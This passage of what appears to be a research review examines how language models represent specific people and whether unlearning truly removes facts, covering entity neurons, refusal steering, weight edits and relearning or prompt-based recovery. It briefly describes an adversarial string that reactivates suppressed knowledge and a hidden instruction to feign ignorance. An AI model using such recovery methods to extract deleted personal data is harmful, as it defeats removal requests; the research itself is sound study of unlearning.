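| Places | 82 | 56 | 68% |
| Organizations | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Other, mostly films and television | 64 | 45 | 70% |

Yona and colleagues don't explain why people did worse, and with only 48 people the difference is borderline statistically significant. One factor may be that people's names tend to have several parts for the model to merge. All 16 entities whose top neuron was in layer 0, where merging has only begun, failed the test, including George W. Bush and "Mary, Princess Royal and Countess of Harewood". But leaving out these 16 hardly narrows the gap.

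The figure for people is also hard to interpret because the category is mixed. It includes Apollo, Ganesha, Helen of Troy, King Arthur, Krishna, Rama and Thor, three of whom passed. It also includes "David", "Francis", "Jacob", "Paul", "Peter" and "Prince", which all passed, although a neuron could pass by responding to a common word. Without these two groups, 17 of 35 people passed. Abraham Lincoln, Michael Jackson and Edgar Allan Poe passed, while George Washington, Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali did not.

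### Activating the neuron without the name

Yona and colleagues also tried the reverse, using questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the vector at the placeholder X to an average over many entities, then changed the activation of one neuron there:

new activation = m + α(v − m)

In this formula, m is the neuron's average activation across entities, v is its activation for the real name, and α is the injection strength. At α = 1, the neuron is as active as it is for the real name. The researchers tried nine values of α, up to 200, and kept the best one for each entity.

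They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. There were 262 questions, two for each of the 131 entities that had passed the suppression test. Given the real name, the model answered 109 of them correctly, and the main comparison uses only those:

- With the right neuron activated, the model answered 63.3% correctly.
- With only the average vector, it answered 1.8% correctly.
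- With another entity's neuron activated, it also answered 1.8% correctly.

Using several neurons hardly helped. Of the 79 entities in this comparison, 41 passed with one neuron and 42 with up to five.

The low scores for the controls make it unlikely that the model was just guessing common answers. But 63.3% is probably an overestimate, because it counts the best of nine strengths for each entity. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a fixed strength as the next step. A strength of 200 also moves the neuron 200 times as far from its average as the real name does, so success at that strength would be weak evidence of how the model normally works. Finally, scoring only the first token can count an answer as correct when its second token would have been wrong.

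### Several spellings, one neuron

When Yona and colleagues repeated the search with altered names, most spelling and phrasing variants of "Barack Obama" again led to neuron 10,941 in layer 2. "FBI" and the bureau's full name shared a different neuron in the same layer. "Paris" written in several languages and scripts led to neuron 231 in layer 1.

An acronym and its expansion share few or no tokens, so these neurons can't be responding to one fixed string. The model must link the different forms within its first few layers. However, the published examples are one person, one organization and one city, and they don't show that a neuron for a person also responds to that person's name in another script.

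### The person or the last word

A neuron can respond to many forms of a name and still not be specific to one entity. The full list of 200 contains three pairs of entities with the same top neuron:

- Helen of Troy and Troy
- Japan and the Empire of Japan
- Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid

The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured activations at the last token of the name. The shared neurons may therefore respond to "Troy", "Japan" and "Madrid" wherever they occur. The Madrid neuron passed the suppression test for both the city and the club, so suppressing it to remove one would also impair recall about the other. The Troy neuron passed for the city but not for Helen. Names with the same last word don't always share a neuron, since Mexico and New Mexico have different ones.

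The equivalent problem for people is a shared surname. No two people on the list share one, and the control for Barack Obama was Donald Trump, whose name has no word in common with his. Michelle Obama would have been a much harder control. Until someone runs that comparison, neuron 10,941 could be tied to Barack Obama or just to the name "Obama". "Will Smith" also passed, but Yona and colleagues report no comparison with other people called Smith.

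### Other models

The results carry over well to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version of the same model trained to follow instructions. It has the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 of its neurons passed the suppression test. In Qwen3-8B, the top neurons are again in early layers, but the causal effects are weaker. The comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy in that model, so the researchers also reported one between London and Paris, which was less noisy.

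Results in the other four model families were even weaker. In the table, a neuron passes the injection test if it brings the probability of the right answer to at least 30% of the probability with the real name and clearly beats both controls.

| Model | Passed suppression, of 200 | Of those, passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
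| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In the four models outside the Qwen family, altered names led to exactly the same neuron only 30% to 50% of the time. Suppressing the Obama neuron in OLMo also reduced recall of facts about Trump. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may explain why Qwen2.5 stands out. Entity cells are currently of little use for removing a person from Llama.

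These are also 200 of the most popular entities in PopQA, and Yona and colleagues found that reliable neurons are more common for popular entities. Someone who asks a company to delete their personal data is probably much less famous than Obama, and may have no reliable neuron.

No independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026, and the evidence from related work is mixed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* supports studying individual neurons because it finds that they describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. But its circuit for subject-verb agreement had about 100 neurons. In models that read both images and text, *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) reports that pruning the neurons most important to a person left knowledge of that person almost intact. Hochman and colleagues found backup routes for most facts, which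 would also make any single neuron less important, but they looked for these routes in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, where entity cells are weak anyway.

### Knowledge neurons

An older line of research looked for neurons tied to single facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. Given several phrasings of one fact, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored each MLP neuron at the blank:

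score = w · ∫₀¹ P′(t·w) dt

Here w is the neuron's normal activation, P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that activation, and P′ is the rate of change of P. The calculation raises the neuron from zero to its normal level in 20 small steps and adds up the effect on the answer. The researchers kept neurons that scored high for most phrasings of a fact, and set the thresholds to leave an average of two to five neurons per fact.

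This method gave an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Two facts of the same kind, such as two people's birthplaces, shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts of different kinds.

Knowledge neurons therefore differ from entity cells. Their average activation was 0.485 in text expressing the fact but 0.019 in text that only mentioned the subject, close to the level in random text. For the footballer Cao Yunding, the neurons for his birthplace were highly active in a sentence saying that he was born in Shanghai, but their activation was slightly negative in a sentence about his red card while playing for Shanghai Shenhua. Removing him by targeting knowledge neurons would require a separate search for every fact about him. Because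 facts about birthplaces share neurons, it could also damage the model's knowledge of other people.

The effects are often too small to change an answer. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar and found one BERT neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing such neurons shifted the model's probabilities but reversed its choice in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%, depending on the model and dataset. The Obama neuron's recall score of 0.123 is also based on probabilities, so it doesn't show how many answers changed.

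Later studies, reviewed in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), also found sets of "degenerate" knowledge neurons, in which the remaining neurons can recover a fact after one neuron is lost.

### Access and storage

Negative ablation changes a neuron's activation while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. A developer could easily make the change permanent by multiplying the neuron's output column in the weight matrix by −3, which has the same effect as multiplying its activation by −3 at every token. Deleting the neuron means setting that column to zero, which is a milder change than the multiplication by −3 that produced the 0.123.

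Dai and colleagues edited weights this way, but to remove one kind of fact about everyone. They zeroed the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among facts about birthplaces. BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose by 107% on birthplaces and by 1.1% on other relations. This result doesn't show whether the weights still contained the birthplaces.

A neuron can strongly affect an answer without storing it. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) repeated the search for knowledge neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small and found many of the same neurons for nearly all of 20 unrelated prompts. Zeroing the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points. Balogh compares such neurons to highway signs, which direct traffic without containing the destination. The test was small and covered only the last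 layer of an old model, whereas entity cells are in early layers.

Yona and colleagues interpret entity cells in a similar way, as access points to facts spread across the rest of the model. The injection experiment fits this view, because the Obama neuron always adds the same vector, scaled up or down, and later layers have to turn that vector into the name of a spouse or a birthplace. Some of the facts could be encoded in the vector itself, and deleting the neuron would then remove them from the weights. But whatever the later layers contribute would remain, and Yona and colleagues report no relearning test to show how much could be recovered.

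## Features that mark a name as known, and switching them off

An entity cell responds to one person, but some features respond to almost any name that a model can recall facts about, and others respond to names that it can't. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 2B, a known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and an unknown-entity feature is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". If an experimenter activated the unknown-entity feature for someone famous, the model might respond as if it had no facts about that person.

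### Finding the features

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from the public database Wikidata. They had the model complete sentences about each entity's attributes, which for players were birthplace, birth date and teams. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

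The rule separates the two groups clearly, but it leaves out people about whom the model can recall only some facts, such as a player's birthplace but not his teams or birth date. Many people who ask a company to delete their data are probably in this position, so the experiments may provide little evidence about them.

The researchers then recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each name. Every feature received a separation score:

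s(unknown) = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it)

A feature's unknown score is the fraction of unknown names it is active on minus the fraction of known names it is active on. A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones therefore has an unknown score of 0.75. The known score reverses the subtraction. To avoid features that only detect, say, obscure songs, Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four entity types and chose the top one. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

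In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then leveled off. The best features in Llama were also in the middle layers. This fits the account of enrichment, since a feature can hardly mark a name as known before the early layers have combined the name's tokens and retrieved information about it.

As a check, the researchers used 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

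| Share of titles that activate | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| the known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The difference is in the expected direction, but the unknown-entity feature was inactive on almost half the titles in both Gemma models. Some titles may have appeared in the training text anyway.

The last token of a famous name is easy to predict from the tokens before it, so a "known" feature might be detecting predictable tokens rather than knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found correlations of at most 0.07 between the features' activity and the probability of the token.

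Spelling is harder to rule out as an explanation. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to tell real entities from invented ones in four models. The probes' AUROC, the chance that they rank a random real entity and a random invented one in the right order, was between 0.859 and 0.934. Guessing gives 0.5, but classifiers given only the text of the name reached up to 0.786. Some of what looks like recognition may therefore be a response to names that look made up. This is less of a problem for Ferrando and colleagues, whose unknown entities are real.

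### Steering toward refusal

To test whether the features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction d to the residual stream while the model ran, which is called steering:

x ← x + α·d

They did this at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. For Gemma 2 2B, they chose α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the vector x. If d is at right angles to x, everything in x falls to about 45% of its previous strength when the next layer rescales the sum to a standard length.

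The researchers asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to nearly 100% for all four entity types, while adding the known-entity direction lowered them slightly. The SAEs came from the base model, which was not trained to refuse, so chat training seems to have used features that already existed.

The model could not have answered these questions correctly anyway. The relevant test for removing a person is on known entities, and for Gemma 2 2B the paper shows only one example, in which the steered model refuses to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. The researchers also tested known entities in Llama 3.1 8B, because that model already refused many questions about unknown ones. Steering increased refusals there too. But the effects in Llama and Gemma 2 9B were weaker than in Gemma 2 2B,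 and in Llama the known-entity direction didn't reduce refusals at all.

They also removed the unknown-entity direction from the weights, a method called weight orthogonalization. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they computed

W_new = W − W·dᵀ·d

where d is a row vector of length 1. This subtracts from each row of W the part that points along d. If d were (1, 0), a row (3, 4) would become (0, 4). No layer can then write anything in that direction, and the edited Gemma 2 2B refused far less often.

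This edit has the wrong effect for removing a person, because it makes the model more likely to answer questions about people it knows nothing about. Removing the known-entity direction instead might make everyone look unfamiliar to the model. Orthogonalization cannot single out Stephen King, because all names share these directions.

### Refusal as the default

More is known about how recognizing a name prevents a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologizes and says it has no record of such a person. When it is just continuing the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "Pickleball".

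The apology comes from a group of "can't answer" features. Features active in any user-assistant conversation turn these on, so the model refuses by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further. With Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate a group of known-entity and known-answer features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

Interventions mostly support this account. Strengthening the known-answer features in the question about Batkin makes the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes replaces "Basketball" with a word like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". However, activating the unfamiliar-name features in the question about Jordan is not enough to produce a refusal. The interventions also work only at strengths well above the features' normal values, so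 these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

Known-entity features can be active even when the model lacks the fact the user asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model refuse to answer. An unlearning method that erases facts about a person but leaves the model's recognition of the name intact could lead the model to invent answers in the same way.

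### Less attention to the name

The unknown-entity direction has effects besides refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues identified head 5 in layer 18 (L18H5) and head 3 in layer 20 (L20H3) as attribute-extraction heads that matter for all four entity types. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, L18H5 promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", and L20H3 promotes "NBA" and "basketball".

Both heads give more attention to a known name than to an unknown one. Adding the unknown-entity direction at the last token of a known name reduced this attention, and adding the known-entity direction to an unknown name increased it. Steering probably has these effects because it changes the vector at the name, which attention depends on.

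The researchers compared the unknown-entity feature with ten random features added at the same strength. The unknown-entity feature reduced average attention significantly more than nine of the random features in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama 3.1 8B, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. The second-best unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 9B outperformed nine.

Reduced attention to the name could make a fact harder to recall even in text where refusing makes no sense, such as an unfinished sentence. But the attention heads still read something from the name, and the parts of the model that respond only to the relation would be unaffected.

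### The same features at normal strength

A feature can have large effects at extreme values without doing much in normal use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether this was true of the two features that Ferrando and colleagues had selected in Gemma 2 2B, in layers 13 and 15. They first repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, with α at 400. The share of responses without a substantive answer, which they call abstention, rose from 33% to 79%, a large effect but well short of 100%. They used the lowest published strength and had a language model judge the answers, whereas Ferrando and colleagues had searched for set phrases.

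Che and Li then set the unknown-entity feature to a value near the 95th percentile of its natural range, only at the last token of the name. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). When they instead set it to the value that steering reaches, at the same token, abstention rose by 12 points.

Che and Li ran a test closer to what removal requires. They paired questions about known and unknown entities, on which abstention differed by 27.7 points, and copied the feature's value from the unknown name to the known one. If the feature alone were responsible for the gap, abstention would have risen by the whole 27.7 points. It rose by about 3 points, or 12% of the gap, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Copying the known-entity feature's value transferred 5% of the gap.

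Another direction worked much better in Llama 3.1 8B. Che and Li computed it by subtracting the average vector for known names from the average for unknown names. Moving known names along this direction to the positions of unknown ones raised abstention by about 40 points, or 89% of the 44.75-point difference between the two groups. In Gemma 2 2B, the same kind of direction transferred 27% of the difference. For making a person look unknown to Llama, this average direction is probably a better starting point than a single SAE feature. Even a perfect transfer would only raise abstention to the model's rate for unknown names, which is below 100%.

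*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a different feature in Gemma 2 2B. The feature was active on 88% of questions about invented entities and on none about real ones, yet multiplying its strength by up to 50 didn't change how often the model refused, possibly because the feature is in layer 22, after the two extraction heads have read the name. Multiplication would also have no effect for a known person, because the feature's activation is zero there.

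The direction that best separated real from invented entities was about 83° from the direction that promotes refusal words. Galeone and colleagues tilted the first direction 15° toward the second and steered the model with the result. The model then refused 60% of questions about plausible-sounding invented entities, up from 13%, and wrongly refused 1 of 55 questions about real ones. The same intervention did not work on Gemma 2 9B.

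Switching off shared known-entity features may do even less. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce what an MLP layer computes. It identified 106 features that were active for Michael Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but not for invented names. Switching them all off caused a 1.8% drop, compared with an average of 7.0% for 535 random features. The experiment used the base model, which doesn't refuse by default, so it tested recall, not refusal.

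### Training one name to look unfamiliar

One group has used recognition features for unlearning. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, changed the weights so that the target's name would activate the features of an unknown name. They first selected known-entity and unknown-entity features in every layer, much as Ferrando and colleagues had. For their unknown names they used sources such as TOFU's invented authors. They then minimized this loss, one randomly chosen layer at a time:

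L = Σ max(z + c, 0) + Σ max(c − z, 0)

The first sum covers the known-entity features and the second the unknown-entity features. z is a feature's strength at the last token of the name, measured before the SAE sets weak features to zero, and c is a margin the experimenter chooses. The first sum reaches zero when every known-entity feature is at −c or below, and the second when every unknown-entity feature is at c or above. Once both are zero, they no longer change the model, whereas gradient ascent has no such stopping point. The only training text is the name, with no facts or questions.

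Yamashita and colleagues tested the method on the 200 people in RWKU, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They compared it with gradient ascent, NPO and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes the model's vectors for the target toward random directions. They report that their method greatly reduced what the models could recall about the target without much damage to other knowledge. Gradient ascent and NPO left the target's recognition features largely unchanged.

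Training on a bare name reduced the model's answers to questions that the training never included, which is encouraging. But the researchers define forgetting as making the target's internal activations look like those of an unknown entity, and the loss directly trains the recognition features to look that way. Success on that measure is therefore weak evidence that anything else has changed, and the model's answers to questions are better evidence.

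It is also unclear why those answers changed. Che and Li found that single recognition features have little effect at normal values, at least in Gemma 2 2B, but Yamashita and colleagues changed many features across many layers, and the combined effect may be larger. In that case, the facts could be intact even though the model no longer recognizes the name. The training may also have damaged the person representation itself, leaving less for the heads to read, and some of the enrichment would then be gone. The loss does not require removing any fact from the weights, so only a relearning test could show how much remains.

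### A switch for one person

Steering could also be made specific to one person without retraining the model. No published test of this seems to have appeared by December 2026, so the following design is reasoning from separate experiments. Because all names share the unknown-entity direction, the model would have to add it only when a detector recognizes the target:

x ← x + g(x)·α·d

Here g(x) is 1 if the detector fires on the vector x at the end of a name, and 0 otherwise. The detector could be a linear probe trained to distinguish Stephen King's representation from other people's, a feature specific to him, or an entity cell if he has a reliable one. In Gemma 2 2B, the switch would go at about layer 15, after the early layers have built the representation and before the heads in layers 18 and 20 read it.

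A developer could build the switch into the weights as one extra MLP neuron. Its row in the matrix A would respond to King's representation, and its column in B would be the unknown-entity direction multiplied by a large number. The neuron would add almost no computation when the model runs.

The detector would need a very low false-positive rate. Suppose one question in 100,000 is about the target, and the detector wrongly fires on one in 1,000 of the others. The model would then receive the unknown-entity push on about 100 questions about other people or things for every question about the target. Questions about relatives, namesakes and writers in the same genre would probably account for many of these errors.

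Switching off these features would also have to work better than telling the model to pretend it doesn't know the person, which can be done without knowing anything about the model's features. *Cortex* (2026) includes such a baseline for RWKU, using a hidden instruction that tells a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model it has "zero knowledge" of ten people, including Stephen King, and must never reveal the restriction.

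### How the switch could fail

The most basic problem is that all the facts would still be in the weights. Anyone with access to the weights could recover the facts without retraining by deleting the extra neuron. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) defines unlearning as making a model as uncertain about a fact as if it had never been trained on it, and treats refusal as a sign of this. Refusal would be a misleading sign here because the neuron causes it directly, whether or not the model still stores the facts.

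The detector could also miss the person. A question about who wrote *The Shining* contains no name to detect, and a question that uses an alias may not trigger the detector. On 500 pairs of questions about the same entity, Che and Li found that Gemma 2 2B was 11.2 percentage points more accurate with a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than with a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Common names also activated the known-entity feature more strongly. A detector trained on full names might likewise respond too weakly to an alias that the model can still use to recall the facts. Since some information about a person moves to later words before the representation is complete, changing only the vector at the name could also be too late.

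The strength α is also difficult to set. Ferrando and colleagues show what happened when they asked Gemma 2 2B where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, with increasing amounts of the unknown-entity direction:

| α | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Born in Berlin |
| 100 | Born in Germany |
| 200 to 400 | Says it has no access to, or can't find, the information |
| 500 | Calls him a professional soccer player |
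| 600 | Says it can't provide the details |
| 800 to 1,000 | Describes a soccer player called Leo Barnhart |

The players in this dataset played basketball, so the response at 500 is made up, even though 500 is within the range the researchers chose for their main experiment. A false biography could be worse than a true one for someone who has asked to be removed.

A model may begin to refuse and then answer anyway. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steered Qwen3-1.7B on questions that it had answered wrongly. Most responses then opened like refusals, but only about a third continued as refusals, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same opening words, without changing its internal vectors, worked just as well. In Gemma 2 2B, 87% of the refusals held when the push was larger than the vector being steered, but only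 30% to 40% did when it was smaller. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact, so Kazei concludes that the direction controls how a response opens and not the knowledge behind it. Because the model had already gotten Kazei's questions wrong, a failed refusal usually led to another error. With a person the model knows well, a failed refusal could reveal the fact that the switch was supposed to hide.

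## What training on outputs leaves inside the model

One argument for targeting a person's representation is that training on outputs hides facts without removing them. That outcome isn't guaranteed, because gradient ascent and NPO can adjust every weight in the model, including those in the early layers that build the representation. But their losses depend only on the probabilities of certain words, and training can lower those probabilities by changing only the last few layers.

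### Why changing late layers is enough

A grafting experiment in *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much of the model is available for this. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on all of TOFU's invented authors and a second copy on all but ten. On questions about those ten, the second copy predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, presumably because many follow from the wording. When the researchers replaced its vector at the current last token with the first copy's vector from the same layer, accuracy rose to 100%.

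A graft at the last layer is bound to work, so the earliest layer from which grafts work reliably is more informative. That layer varied widely between inputs and was often well before the last. The layers after it only have to turn an answer already in the vector into a word, which even a model that never learned about the author can do. Training on outputs can achieve its objective by disrupting this conversion.

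The disruption also harms the model's other answers, because the same layers produce them. Kim and colleagues also applied NPO's loss at the layer where each answer first became stably readable, instead of at the output. In a single run, the score on questions the model should still answer rose from 0.859 to 0.945, about the same as for the partial copy.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that a model can hide a fact completely without losing it. The model computes its final token scores as W·R + b, where R is the last layer's vector. Suppose a direction v in R encodes the fact, and moving R along v raises every token's score by the same amount. The softmax cancels equal increases, so the output doesn't change. In general:

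I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)  and  I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

S is the fact, Z is the next token and C is the text so far. μ is the average position along v for each value of S, and N measures how widely μ is spread. τ² is the variance of the noise along v, and ε measures how far W departs from treating all tokens equally along v. W alone determines ε, while the earlier layers determine N and τ². R can therefore contain a great deal of information about the fact even when the output contains none.

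This proves that hiding is possible, but it doesn't prove that training causes it. A loss on particular strings can also fail simply because the model writes the same answer slightly differently. Kim and colleagues asked for the name of a geology author born in Karachi, who is named Hina Ameen in TOFU. After NPO, the model answered "HinaAmeen", without the space.

### Where the changes occur

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for the weights responsible by undoing the changes piece by piece. They used DPO, and gradient ascent with a retain term, to remove ten well-known concepts each from Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. They then restored parts of the original model, five layers at a time, and measured

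recovery = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring)

where the error is the squared difference between the model's token scores and the original model's.

Restoring B, the MLP matrix whose columns hold what each neuron adds, gave a recovery below 0.001 at every depth. Restoring the neurons' activations, σ(A·h), in only the last two or three layers gave a recovery of 0.8 or more. Restoring activations and attention outputs together gave over 0.9.

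The 0.8 is weaker evidence than it looks because the restored activations come from the original model, which still contains the facts. Activations close to the output may already encode the answer, so restoring them could bring it back even if unlearning had erased everything in the earlier layers. The result for B doesn't have this problem. Undoing every change to the stored columns made no difference, so the forgetting must have come from something else.

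### Concept vectors

A more direct test is to check whether those columns still encode the concept after unlearning. Hong, Yu and colleagues built a benchmark for this, ConceptVectors, in 2024 and describe it in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025). A concept vector is a column of B that, when projected onto the vocabulary, gives tokens about one concept, such as "Harry", "Hog", "Vol" and "wand" for Harry Potter.

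Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B each have 352,256 such columns. The researchers discarded 30% with a simple score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the rest expressed a concept, and reviewed the best ones by hand. They then added random noise to each candidate and kept it only if the model's answers about that concept changed substantially while its answers about five other concepts did not. This left 285 concept vectors. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B. Scores measure word overlap with the original model's answers, so 1 means no change.

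| Method | Overlap of the vector's top tokens before and after | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| Damaging the concept vector | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Output-level training changed the model's answers about everything but barely changed the concept vectors. Damaging a single column had a much more specific effect, although the researchers had chosen these columns for their specificity. The score of 0.532 also implies that much of the information about each concept is stored elsewhere in the model.

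An unchanged column affects the output only if its neuron still activates. For ten of the concepts, the average activation on relevant questions was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after gradient ascent with a retain term, and 1.42 after DPO. Adding an automatically generated string designed to defeat the model's restrictions raised these to 4.02, 3.51 and 2.92. With the string added, both unlearned models activated the concept vectors more strongly than the original model did on ordinary questions.

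The main limitation for removing a person is which layers these vectors come from. The researchers took them from layers 12 to 27 of Llama and 8 to 28 of OLMo, because columns in earlier layers seemed to express general ideas or grammar. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about the early MLP layers that enrich the model's representation of a person's name.

### Measuring how deep the forgetting goes

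Newer work measures whether the facts are still in the model's vectors as it answers. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, copy vectors from an unlearned model into the original one, at the positions where it is about to produce the answer. If the original model can still produce the answer from them, the fact has survived. As a baseline they do the same with a model that never learned the fact. For each layer,

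erasure = (drop in the answer's log-probability with the unlearned model's vectors) / (drop with the baseline model's vectors)

They limit this ratio to between 0 and 1 and average it over the layers that encode the fact, giving more weight to layers with a larger baseline drop. A score of 1 means the fact is as absent as if the model had never learned it.

Researchers tested eight methods on the TOFU benchmark with a one-billion-weight Llama model. In one model trained to say "I don't know", the score was 0.624 for yes-or-no questions but only 0.025 for people's names. The researchers suggest that "I don't know" partly negates a "yes" but is unrelated in meaning to a name, so for names only the output changes.

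Other output-level methods changed the model's internal representations much more. With settings chosen without regard to this score, gradient ascent with a retain term scored 0.515, NPO 0.619, and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that adjusts for answer length, 0.739. AltPO, which trains the model toward plausible false answers, scored 0.816. A cutoff of 0.77 best separated models trained with the facts from models trained without them, so AltPO's vectors look more like those of the second group. The claim that training on outputs changes only the outputs is therefore too general, at least for invented people in a small model.

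The same experiments cast doubt on vocabulary projection as a test of removal. For the answer "historical fiction" in a model trained with DPO to express ignorance, projection gave an erasure score of 0.801, while copying the vectors gave 0.209. Training had apparently moved the information into a form that projection couldn't detect but the original model's later layers could use.

Reisizadeh and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about NPO. They trained a new output matrix for each layer on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested it on the rest. One question was when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The unlearned 7B model output 2004, but the matrix trained on layer 28 of its 32 layers produced the correct year, 2005. They found similar leaks with RMU, which had looked robust in earlier researchers' tests with linear probes and multiple-choice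 questions. Some test answers may be guessable from training questions about the same person or event, so not every correct answer shows that the fact survived.

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) estimates how close a fact is to the model's output pathway. In most of the unlearned models, including ones that passed standard tests, the forgotten facts were much closer to that pathway than in a model that never learned them. The closer a fact was, the less retraining the model needed to recover it.

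### When a surviving trace is usable

*Hidden not Deleted* traces suppression most completely, but it studies small autoencoders rather than language models. These networks compress 16 artificial attributes into four numbers and then reconstruct them. In the main experiments, attributes A and B point in opposite directions along one axis, so removing B's direction would also remove A.

The researchers froze the compression step and trained such a network to stop outputting B. The network did this mostly by lowering B's output until a threshold set it to zero. Restoring B's original bias, a single number, raised the AUROC for detecting B from 0.505 to 0.815. The recovery was partial, and at a false-alarm rate of about 1% the network detected B in 35.5% of the inputs that contained it.

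Another repair made the output larger but useless, because inputs containing only A produced an even larger one. Similarly, a test of whether a language model has recovered facts about a person should include questions for which the same answer would be wrong, because a model that outputs "Maine" more often for everyone has not recovered King's home state.

When the compression step could also adapt, B's contribution shrank to about a hundredth of its former size, and restoring the bias no longer helped. A nonlinear probe still detected B with an AUROC of 0.722, but adding a little noise reduced this to 0.502, about chance. *Hidden not Deleted* therefore gives evidence both that a usable signal can remain when the output doesn't show it and that a detectable signal can be too weak to use.

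### Recovering facts by retraining

Relearning tests check whether a language model can still use information after unlearning. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, that retraining on harmless related text can be enough to bring the information back. They trained Llama 2 7B on material about Harry Potter, made it forget that material, and retrained it on passages that never mentioned "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked who campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" after unlearning and "Hermione Granger" after retraining.

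Such attacks recovered the missing keyword more than 70% of the time when the unlearning was light. Recovery became harder with more unlearning. More retraining didn't always help, and in the experiment with TOFU's fictional authors, success fell after about 40 steps.

Some apparent recoveries may not be real. The LessWrong post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that retraining on unrelated math problems raised multiple-choice scores on forgotten hazardous knowledge for five of six unlearning methods. But only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine. The others came with contradictory reasoning or broken text.

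Retraining also requires the weights or a fine-tuning service, which someone using a chatbot doesn't have. This is a reasonable argument for output-level training in a closed product, but it doesn't apply to openly released models such as Llama. Even in a closed product, some recovery methods need only a prompt.

### Recovering facts without retraining

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested three methods that don't retrain the model:

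- Sampling answers at random according to their probabilities, instead of always taking the likeliest token.
- Repeating the question's key words, in case unlearning has only reduced the model's attention to them.
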